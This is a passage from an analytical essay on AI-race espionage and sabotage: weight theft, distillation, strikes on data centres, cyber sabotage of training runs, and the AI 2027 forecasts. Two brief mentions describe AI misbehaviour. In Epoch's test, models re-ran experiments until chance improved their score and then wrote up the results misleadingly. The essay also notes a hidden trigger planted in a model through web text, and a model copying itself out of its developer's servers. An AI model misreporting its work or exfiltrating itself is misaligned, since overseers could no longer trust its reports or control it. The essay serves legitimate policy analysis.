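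These results also expose a weakness in the hypothesis. If it predicts that states that "feel threatened" tend to sabotage, it will fit almost any case, because a lagging state can feel threatened too. Fuhrmann and Kreps explain attacks by how threatened the attacker felt, and none of their three factors measures who was ahead. A lagging state that saw the leader's next AI model as a danger to its survival would have the same motive that Israel had in 1981. For China and the United States, two of the three factors would apply, since they fought each other in Korea and their interests clearly conflict. The third, that the target is not a democracy, would not apply to an attack on the United States. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy.

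### When the weaker side attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps chose only targets without nuclear weapons, so we can't learn much from their study about a laggard's attacks on a nuclear leader. Fuhrmann's case histories include a few such attacks. The table lists the main examples of attacks and plans by position.

| Attacker and target | Date | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies against Germany | 1942–44 | Ahead, but afraid of being behind | Months of lost heavy water; effect on a bomb disputed |
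| Israel against Iraq | 1981 | Ahead | Reactor destroyed; longer-term effect disputed |
| Israel against Syria | 2007 | Ahead | Reactor heavily damaged |
| United States and Israel (attributed) against Iran | Discovered in 2010 | Ahead | About 1,000 centrifuges lost; delay disputed |
| Iran against Iraq | 1980 | Roughly level | Minor damage to the reactor |
| Iraq against Iran | From 1984 | Roughly level | Repeated damage to an unfinished power plant |
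| Egypt against Israel | 1967 | Behind | Planned only |
| Libya against Israel | After 1981 | Behind | Sought partners and found none |
| Pakistan against India | 1984 | Behind | Considered only |
| Iraq against Israel | 1991 | Behind | Missiles missed by a wide margin |

Of the four laggards, only Iraq went through with an attack on a leader's nuclear facilities, and the attack failed. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during a war in which American aircraft were already bombing Iraq's nuclear plants, so it had little left to lose by provoking anyone.

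This supports the hypothesis, but the reasons for the pattern may not apply to AI. Some laggards couldn't carry out an attack without help. Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for it, and Egypt may have counted on the Soviet Union. An attack on a leader also risked nuclear retaliation, and destroying the plant that made a rival's bombs would have left the existing bombs intact. An AI leader's next model doesn't exist until its training run is finished, so a laggard that acts before then can still prevent it.

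### Secrets stolen from AI companies

Few cases of AI theft or sabotage are on record, and the best-documented one is less clear than it first looked. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began copying thousands of pages of confidential documents about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

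Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the convictions for theft but threw out those for economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the espionage charges required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only that he wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

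Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

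The case shows that one employee could copy valuable AI secrets from a leading company for months, but it doesn't show that China ordered the copying. Mahmood (2026) wrote in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an April report for an American advocacy group, that Ding had worked with Chinese intelligence officers, but the judge's later findings contradict this. Mahmood gives a better example of theft by a state from the aviation industry. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, spent about five years recruiting people inside American and French companies to obtain aircraft engine designs, and a jury convicted him in 2021. China was behind in that industry and had factories that could use the designs, as the hypothesis predicts.

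### Distillation and stolen weights

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and the American security agencies have described are far larger than anything Ding did. One Chinese company, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Mahmood adds that OpenAI, Google and xAI have reported similar campaigns against their models. A US House committee concluded in 2025 that another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had very probably distilled OpenAI's models to build V3 and R1, its best-known models at the time.

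Part of the case against DeepSeek was that its model's answers often identified it as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. That might well explain the wrong name, if the pages included enough ChatGPT conversations. It would not explain the thousands of fraudulent accounts at Anthropic, which somebody had to set up deliberately.

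Mahmood also argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that distillation must be the reason. This is weak evidence, because a competent follower that read published papers, hired well and bought what chips it could might also stay a few months behind. How much of the leader's ability distillation can transfer, and how far it removes the need to steal the weights, are separate questions.

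None of these cases involved copying a frontier model's weights. The claim that foreign states regularly steal them comes from employees of American AI companies, whom Gladstone AI interviewed for a 2025 report. According to Mahmood, some joked that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Such employees know how poor their company's security is, but not necessarily whether anyone has taken the weights. There is better evidence of attempts to break in. OpenAI reported that a Chinese hacking group had been targeting it with deceptive emails since at least 2024.

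Mahmood's title also mentions sabotage, but the report treats direct Chinese sabotage of American AI mostly as a future possibility. In its clearest example of someone tampering with a model's training, a Western researcher acting alone planted a hidden trigger in a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, by posting text on the internet. So far, the public record contains much more copying by the lagging state's companies than disruption by its government.

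### Data centres in the Iran war

Iran, a weaker state, has since attacked a leader's computing infrastructure. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. The strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in AWS's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps stopped working across the region.

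Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to find out what role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon would not comment on that claim, but said a nearby explosion had caused the damage in Bahrain. The case for deliberate targeting is stronger in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the drones were accurate enough to hit a large building. After the strikes, another Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

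RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to make the Gulf states' support for the United States expensive, send a message to those who help the American military, and disrupt everyday life. Slowing American AI development doesn't seem to have been the aim. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings hosted any of it. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, which is fairly easy for many kinds of cloud computing.

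Iran's strikes are a poor match for sabotage in an AI race. They hit ordinary cloud services rather than a known training run, and the two sides were already at war, so Iran had less to fear from retaliation than a peacetime attacker would. American and Israeli forces had also attacked Iran's digital infrastructure, both physically and by cyberattack. But the strikes show that a state with no prospect of matching American AI can reach American-owned computing abroad. That will matter more if companies go ahead with plans such as Stargate UAE, which Kahn says would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

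### Where the comparison breaks down

Stolen model weights can often be put to use faster than a stolen bomb design, which makes theft more attractive in AI than the nuclear history suggests. The Soviet Union spent years building the reactors and factories it needed to use the design it stole. A state that steals weights needs chips, and may already own enough of them to start using the model within days. But stolen weights also lose their value sooner. The implosion design that worked in 1945 worked just as well in 1949, whereas a four-year-old AI model is of little use to a state that wants to catch up.

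A state lagging in AI also has more reason to consider sabotage than the Soviet Union did. A state that got the bomb a few years late could still deter its rival. If a lead in AI compounds, a state that comes second may never be able to deter the leader, and stopping the leader from finishing may look better than copying a model that the leader is about to replace. Laggards rarely attacked leaders in past races, but coming second in those races was tolerable.

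The record is also incomplete in ways that skew it. We know about the Soviet spies largely because American codebreakers deciphered Soviet cables and Russian archives partly opened, and about the East German ones because their state collapsed. Thefts by states that still exist and have kept their secrets are mostly missing, as are many failed attempts. Air raids leave visible damage, but covert sabotage can pass for an accident or bad engineering, as Stuxnet did for a time. If a lagging state ever caused a fault in a leader's laboratory and the engineers there blamed themselves, historians could not count it.

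## How far would stolen weights carry a state that is behind?

With enough chips, a state that stole the leader's best model could catch up within weeks. It would keep up only until the leader finished a better model, because the stolen weights contain very little of what goes into making the next one. How fast it then fell behind would depend on its own chips, its researchers and the know-how it had stolen. China could probably benefit a great deal from a theft for some months, while Russia would gain little beyond the use of a very good tool.

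### What the file contains

A state that steals weights mainly gains a working model, which it can use and train further. In *AI 2027*, China is doing both with its stolen copy of Agent-2 by August.

The weights also reveal the model's architecture. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks they reveal little else about how a company does its research. The architecture alone may not be worth much to China, because Chinese companies design good ones themselves and release them with their open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

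The file doesn't contain the training data in a form a thief could easily reuse, although the thief might recover some fragments. It also lacks the practice tasks on which the model learned to program, the training software, and the records of what the researchers tried and abandoned. All of this is expensive to recreate. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars just paying people to record themselves solving long tasks.

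If a company trained a model on its internal documents, or let it keep learning from its daily work, the weights might also contain some of the company's secrets, which a thief could try to extract by questioning the model. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted this, because today's models contain little information about the methods behind them and might not reveal even that when asked. That seems right for most current models, but less so for one that does much of its developer's research and learns from it, as Agent-2 does in the story. Banerjee doesn't expect much from this route either, and adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets already.

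### Why a state would want it

Banerjee lists seven reasons to steal a model's weights, but the same reader pointed out that the first two are reasons not to. One is that the thief doesn't gain research insights. The other is that the thief can't make much money by selling access to the model. A state like Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If it offered a model that OpenAI hadn't released yet, OpenAI could release the model too and win the customers back.

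Selling the weights to another government might bring in more than $100 million, but Banerjee isn't sure they would be worth that much and assumes that only countries in the AI race would buy them. Someone who believes AI should be free for all might also publish the weights. A government probably wouldn't publish them, because the owner could show where the model came from, for instance by having secretly trained it to respond to a passphrase. The list also includes a model copying itself out of its developer's servers, which isn't a state's motive.

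That leaves two motives for a lagging state to steal a model. It could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. It would need chips for this, but it wouldn't have to keep up with the leader afterwards. Or it could use the model to speed up its own AI research, which Banerjee considers the more valuable use. In his example, OpenAI is using an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its research five times as fast. A state that stole GPT-8 could do the same, and would find it much easier to overtake the leader. Stealing a model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth the effort, especially if the theft makes the company tighten its security.

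This argument explains why the Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* find it hard to decide when to steal a model. When OpenBrain first gets Agent-1, stealing it would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster. A later model would help more, but OpenBrain might have improved its security by then. The leaders expect to get only one chance, and they decide to wait for Agent-2.

Stolen weights would not by themselves put a lagging state ahead. Suppose that, without help from AI, a state does a tenth as much AI research as the leader, and then steals the model that makes the leader's research five times as fast. At best, the state's research also becomes five times as fast, so it still does a tenth as much as the leader. The theft gives it the leader's current model and stops the leader's better tools from widening the difference in speed. To get ahead, the state must be better at something else, or the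 leader must stop. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, China takes the lead only because the American government has ordered OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4.

### What catching up takes

A state that steals a model's weights first needs enough chips to run it. In the scenario, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2. A rival with half as much compute could run the same number with 12% of its compute. China could do that, but a country with a hundredth of OpenBrain's compute could run only about 40,000 copies, even if it used every chip it had.

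Getting the copies to run well also takes work. The fictional China has a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best, and they are harder to use. The same model can also achieve more with more compute. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The gap between a leader and a large state that had stolen its weights would be far smaller, but the leader would still get more out of the same model.

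Chips for experiments are a bigger problem. AI researchers, human or not, have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training something. OpenBrain spends 25% of its compute on experiments, about four times as much as on running Agent-3. When it first puts Agent-3 to work, it has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

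Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for this bottleneck. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the speed of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of one times the other:

speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

Four times the labour therefore gives only twice the speed. The formula also gives a rough estimate of a thief's speed. A thief with the leader's model and half the leader's chips, divided between uses in the same way, has half the AI labour and half the experiment compute. Since √(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.5, it moves at half the leader's speed. If it ran as many copies as OpenBrain and accepted fewer experiments, it would reach about 60%, so dividing the chips better makes up for only a small part of the shortage.

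A state that steals weights also needs good researchers. Even in June 2027, when Agent-3 writes all the code, OpenBrain's research would slow by half without its human staff. Dean estimated that in 2024 the leading American company had about 1,000 employees with access to its important secrets, while the leading Chinese company had 200. He expected both to have about 300 by April 2027, because AI would do more of the work and both sides would try to keep spies out. If so, as the race went on, China would be held back less by its shortage of experienced people and more by its shortage of chips.

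### Could the stolen model work out the rest?

The file also lacks the leader's unpublished methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested something similar to whether a good enough model could rediscover them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Epoch chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to come up with something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access.

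Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly, so people had to check everything.

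Models that had prior knowledge of the technique did better, but still didn't match it. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in training and got the best score of the group by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

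So a thief who steals a model or a description of a method still needs people who can make the method work. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result for forecasts, because Epoch tested a single technique on a modest budget, and Owen and Bye say that models a year older would have scored far worse.

Anthropic evidently thinks its secrets are worth protecting separately from its weights. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of progress in methods and details of what was holding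 the research back, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A rival who knew which problems were slowing Anthropic down might avoid months of work on the wrong ones. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, so the cuts don't prove the information would help a rival as much as Anthropic says.

### Why weapons are harder to copy

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that stealing military technology helps less than people tend to assume, because modern weapons are so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. They were disputing the view, held by many scholars, that a country behind in technology has an advantage because it can copy what others paid to invent. Many parts of a modern weapon have to work together, and much of the knowledge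 of how to make them do so lies in the experience of engineers and organisations, which a spy can't easily steal.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two cases. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships fairly quickly. China had a much harder time matching American stealth fighters, despite extensive spying. The paper's title is now a little dated, since China has built hundreds of its own J-20 stealth fighters. Complexity seems to have delayed China rather than stopped it, but a delay of many years is a long time in an AI race.

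A state that steals a model avoids most of this difficulty at first, because it has the finished product and can copy it perfectly without understanding why it works. This is closer to stealing an aircraft, and a machine that makes more of them for the price of the electricity, than to stealing the aircraft's plans.

The argument applies again once the thief wants to build the next model. The thief then needs the experience that Gilli and Gilli describe, such as knowing which results to trust and why a large training run has gone wrong. Unlike a stolen aircraft, a stolen model can help build its successor, so the outcome depends mainly on how useful that help is. If AI can already do most of a research engineer's job, the thief needs far less experience of its own. Epoch's results suggest that models could not yet do that much in 2026.

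### How the gap closes and reopens in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, China has about 10% of the world's AI compute by August 2027, and DeepCent uses almost all of it. OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Cotra's formula also gives half the pace for a project with half the compute.

China's position could easily get worse. The White House has a plan to take over the other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of compute to 50%. China would then have a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and, according to the formula, progress at a fifth of its pace. China has already merged its companies' efforts and has no similar step left to take.

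Dean's research multipliers show what happens before and after the theft in February 2027.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's speed as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft makes DeepCent's research much faster, but OpenBrain's research speeds up almost as much in the same months. Agent-3 is running by March, a month after China steals Agent-2, so the stolen model is the best in the world for a few weeks at most. DeepCent's relative speed rises slightly, from 75% to 80%, and then falls by half. The theft mainly improves China's position, because it no longer has to do the research that led to Agent-2.

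Suppose the theft had left the two projects exactly level in April. If both multipliers then rose at a steady percentage rate until August, OpenBrain would do about 50 months' worth of ordinary research in those four months and DeepCent about 26. DeepCent would be behind again by two years' worth of ordinary research, which is about one month's work at OpenBrain's new speed. The gap in the scenario is two months, partly because DeepCent wasn't quite level in April.

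American sabotage explains some of the later decline, but most of the gap would have reopened without it. Dean puts the reduction in China's research speed at 10% in August and 40% in December. Without the sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier would have been about 11 in August, less than half of OpenBrain's, and about 333 in December, about a third of OpenBrain's.

Whether the theft did China any lasting good depends on whether its lag is measured in calendar time or in research progress. China went from six months behind to two, and was still two months behind in October, but those two months came to represent more research than the original six. At the end of 2026, six months of OpenBrain's work was worth at most 12 months at the old human pace. By August, two months of its work could be worth as much as 50 months at that pace. China would presumably have been even further behind without Agent-2,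 so the theft did help, but mostly by limiting how much ground China lost.

For a government worried about its survival, the gap in AI capabilities probably matters more than how many months behind it is. Delaney makes this point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* about superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans in every strategically important field. He argues that if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, the United States would be unlikely to gain the power to push China aside, even if it reached superintelligence first. China might expect to keep up by following closely, or by continuing to steal models while AI research speeds up. Delaney objects that China may have too little compute to compete even with the same models.

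So a state in China's position would need to steal repeatedly, and more often as the leader's progress sped up. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China loses its last spy and faces better security just when it most needs another copy. The scenario concludes that DeepCent will have to train its own models from then on.

### How 2026 compares

The gap between China and the United States in late 2026 looks much like the one in the story. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Chinese companies have released most of the strongest open-weight models, but this is only an indirect measure of the gap between the two countries. In the story, China is about six months behind before it steals Agent-2.

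The real gap could be wider or narrower than Epoch's figure, which covers only cybersecurity. Developers on both sides may also have better models that they haven't released. American companies probably withhold more, since their Chinese rivals have built much of their reputation on giving models away.

Figures for compute are older and less certain. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and secret Chinese clusters would be among the easiest to miss. Still, the shares are close to the 70% and 10% in the *AI 2027* scenario. A more important difference is that several Chinese companies still compete with each other for chips, so none has anything like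 the national project that receives the stolen model in the scenario.

AI began speeding up AI development sooner than many people expected. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase.

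A research multiplier differs slightly from this because it covers only methods. If methods normally account for half of all progress and compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra makes slightly different assumptions and gets a multiplier of 2.5 to 3. In the story, Agent-2 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, shortly before China steals the model. By this measure, a real company already has roughly the kind of model that Banerjee thinks a state would most want to steal.

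That comparison makes the case look stronger than it is. METR's estimate relies on benchmark scores for well-defined tasks, and it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, hadn't seen it either.

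METR's finding is consistent with Epoch's, although the two seem to conflict. METR reports that AI still can't make the most important contributions to training a model without human help. It seems to be making skilled researchers much faster rather than replacing them. Cotra estimates that it multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, and staff there put the figure at about 12. A state that stole the model in 2026 would get the speed-up only for researchers it already had. China has plenty of good researchers, but most other countries don't.

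### Free models and distillation

A state that steals a model gains only the difference between that model and the best one it could have used anyway, so it has less reason to steal if it can download one that is nearly as good. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

By Epoch's figure, that difference is more than six months in cybersecurity, which is quite a long time at the current pace. A METR report cited in *AI 2027* found that the length of coding tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months from 2024 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress in skills relevant to AI research is still fast. On the four-month trend, a model from six and a half months ago can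 handle tasks only about a third as long as the best current model can.

Open-weight models weaken the case for theft much more for some states than for others. Russia or Iran can download a Chinese model and get most of what a stolen American one would give them, without risking retaliation. China gains much less from being able to download these models, because its own companies made many of them. Those models are already the reason it is six months behind rather than two years, and a theft would still move it forward.

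For China, distillation is a closer substitute for theft, and the campaigns that American companies and security agencies have described suggest that some Chinese companies find it worthwhile. A company can distill from any model that customers can reach, for little more than the price of the answers. But the imitation may match the original well only on the kinds of question the company asked. The model's owner can also close the company's accounts, whereas a thief with the weights could distill smaller models from the original for as long as it liked.

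Neither method gives a rival a model that its developer hasn't released. OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-2, so in February 2027 China can't distill it and has to steal it. OpenBrain doesn't release a cheaper version of Agent-3 until July. DeepCent could then start distilling a model better than a typical OpenBrain employee, but OpenBrain has been using the full Agent-3 since March and is about to move on to Agent-4.

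The case for theft therefore depends heavily on how long companies use their best models internally before selling them. According to Wildeford, the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when unreleased models are included. If he is right, a lagging state that judges by the models it can download or distill will have a poor idea of how far behind it is. A leader that released each model as soon as it was ready would give rivals less reason to steal its weights, but would also let them start distilling sooner.

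## How much could a lagging state slow the leader?

A lagging state that can't get the leader's newest model, or can't keep up after stealing one, can still try to slow the leader down. In AI 2027, Chinese sabotage never slows the American project's research by more than 5%. But that forecast is about cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres could do much more damage, which would take far longer to repair, though they would carry a greater risk of war.

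### The forecast in AI 2027

Dean estimates the effect of sabotage at under 1% on both sides until the end of 2025, and gives estimates for four later dates. The table shows these estimates beside each project's hacking horizon, the length of hacking task that its best AI can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a team of five top professionals would take.

| Date | China slows the US by | The US slows China by | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon |
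|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | 2% | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 2% | 3% | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 3% | 10% | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| December 2027 | 5% | 40% | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours |

With a 5% slowdown in December, OpenBrain's research multiplier reaches 1,000 instead of about 1,053. If each slowdown rate applied throughout the four months before its date, China would delay OpenBrain by about 12 days in 2027, and the United States would delay DeepCent by about nine weeks.

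Dean's worked example doesn't agree with these figures. In it, Chinese sabotage holds OpenBrain's August multiplier to 25 instead of 27.78, a slowdown of 10%. Dean's table lists 3%, which implies a multiplier of about 25.8 without sabotage. Dean's definition of the slowdown rate is slightly ambiguous and could mean a share of the multiplier's growth since April rather than of the whole multiplier, but that reading gives about 25.6, so it doesn't explain the difference. Dean most likely took the 10% from the wrong row, since it is the figure for American sabotage of China in the same month. The 3% also fits better with the rest of the forecast, in which Chinese attacks do less damage because Chinese AI is much worse at hacking.

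Dean thinks American sabotage would do even more harm if China's main site were less isolated. Dean tentatively expects defenders on both sides to gain the advantage in 2028.

### The poll question behind it

The larger American figures rest partly on one question from Dean's small online poll of January 2025. Participants imagined a cyberwar in which the United States and China attacked each other's AI projects, and China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day. They estimated that the American AI would need a horizon of 23.2 days for the United States to gain at least an extra month of lead within three months.

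A project that loses one month in three is slowed by about 33%. In December 2027 OpenBrain's horizon is 50 times as long as DeepCent's, so a slowdown of 40% is close to what the poll implies. In August OpenBrain's horizon is only four times as long, and nobody asked the participants how much damage a fourfold advantage would do.

The Chinese figures have even less support, because the poll question was about a leader attacking a laggard and Dean had to extrapolate to the reverse case. Between August and December, DeepCent's horizon falls from a quarter of OpenBrain's to a fiftieth, yet the damage China does rises from 3% to 5%. This is a little odd, but it could make sense, since Dean expects both sides to worry less about secrecy by then, and bolder attacks may do more harm. Still, it's a guess that can't be checked against the poll.

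The extra month is also a net gain, because both countries attack in the question. The more damage participants expected China to do, the higher their answer should have been. We can't tell from the 23.2 how much damage they expected.

### Weaker tools and more targets

A lagging attacker has to get past a defender with better AI. Dean forecasts that by August, OpenBrain's AIs will be able to do as much hacking in a working day as 250 top professionals, while DeepCent's will match 60. OpenBrain also uses its AIs to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

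But Dean partly assumes this disadvantage. To extend the forecast through 2027, Dean had hacking ability rise in step with the research multiplier, so a country that lags in AI research automatically lags in hacking too. A real country might be behind in AI but have excellent human hackers and decades of practice, a combination that often came up in the Intelligence Rising games.

Stealing Agent-2 also improves China's tools a good deal. In April each side's AIs can do a day's work for about 15 top hackers, although OpenBrain is still better at long tasks. A state that planned both operations might therefore steal first and attack soon afterwards, while its tools were nearly as good as the leader's. But a leader who noticed the theft would already be tightening security.

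The number of leading projects matters too. China has one main target in AI 2027, but three in the AI Futures Project's second scenario, where the American companies are at most a month apart. If China completely stopped the best of them, another would reach the same point within a month. To delay the United States by three months, China would have to slow all three.

A thief has to succeed only once. Suppose that each operation, whether theft or sabotage, has an even chance of working against any one of the three companies, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of stealing at least one model is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, while the chance of sabotaging all three companies is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

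The saboteur's odds may be better than that, because AI companies share some of their infrastructure. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and no one publicly confirmed a common cause. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after a failure at its data centre in Memphis. An attack on a site like that could slow several companies at once. However, SpaceXAI had some of its services running again after about three and a half hours, so an attacker would need to do much more damage.

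China's single guarded site is harder to get into than the scattered American data centres, but an American attacker who does get in will find most of the project there.

### How quickly training recovers

During a training run, the software regularly saves a copy of the half-finished model, called a checkpoint. If something breaks, engineers go back to the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9% (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). Without such a system, a company might save one every half hour.

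Companies have had to get good at keeping large training runs going because they often break down. ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a run at Meta on about 32,000 chips. So these companies already lose 3% to 5% of their training time to ordinary faults, about as much as Dean expects the leader to lose to Chinese sabotage at worst. Training time isn't the same as research speed, but the comparison suggests that a leader could absorb losses of this size without much trouble.

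Bigger training runs are more fragile. Meta's engineers found that with 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes. Under the usual method, all the chips must then stop and restart together, which takes up to ten minutes and leaves only 44% of the time for training. If a saboteur doubled the number of failures, the run would hardly progress. Meta's newer method restarts only the affected group of chips while the others continue, which cuts the interruption to three minutes and raises productive time to 80%. Doubling the failures would then reduce productive time to about two-thirds, which would still be a serious loss.

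These recovery times apply to faults that engineers can see. At ByteDance, a fault with a clear error message took about a minute to notice and two to 15 minutes to locate. More than a tenth of incidents gave no clear signal, and in one of these the engineers needed over eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions in which calculations had gone wrong to seven servers. Those investigations took several hours to several days.

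A careful saboteur would presumably prefer a fault that nobody notices. Checkpoints help less against such a fault, because engineers can't go back to a clean copy until they know when the damage began. Dean estimates that a hidden fault could delay a project by weeks or months, which is longer than any delay in the ByteDance or Meta records. But those records cover accidents, and an opponent could plant a second fault while engineers were looking for the first.

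A company may also stop work out of caution, as OpenAI did in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). That was the company's own decision, and a developer that found foreign hackers in its network might well make the same one. The attack could then delay its work by weeks even if the hackers had damaged nothing.

### Speed, intensity and control

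An attacker could try to get around all this with one big cyberattack at the right moment. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that covert cyber operations are badly suited to such a task. They work by secretly exploiting weaknesses in someone else's system, which forces a trade-off between three things an attacker wants:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation to its effect
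- intensity, how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control, how far the attacker can determine what happens in the target system and afterwards.

Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. A larger effect usually requires access to more systems, which gives the victim more chances to notice the intrusion. Hackers who want to be sure of the result need longer to prepare and often have to settle for a smaller effect.

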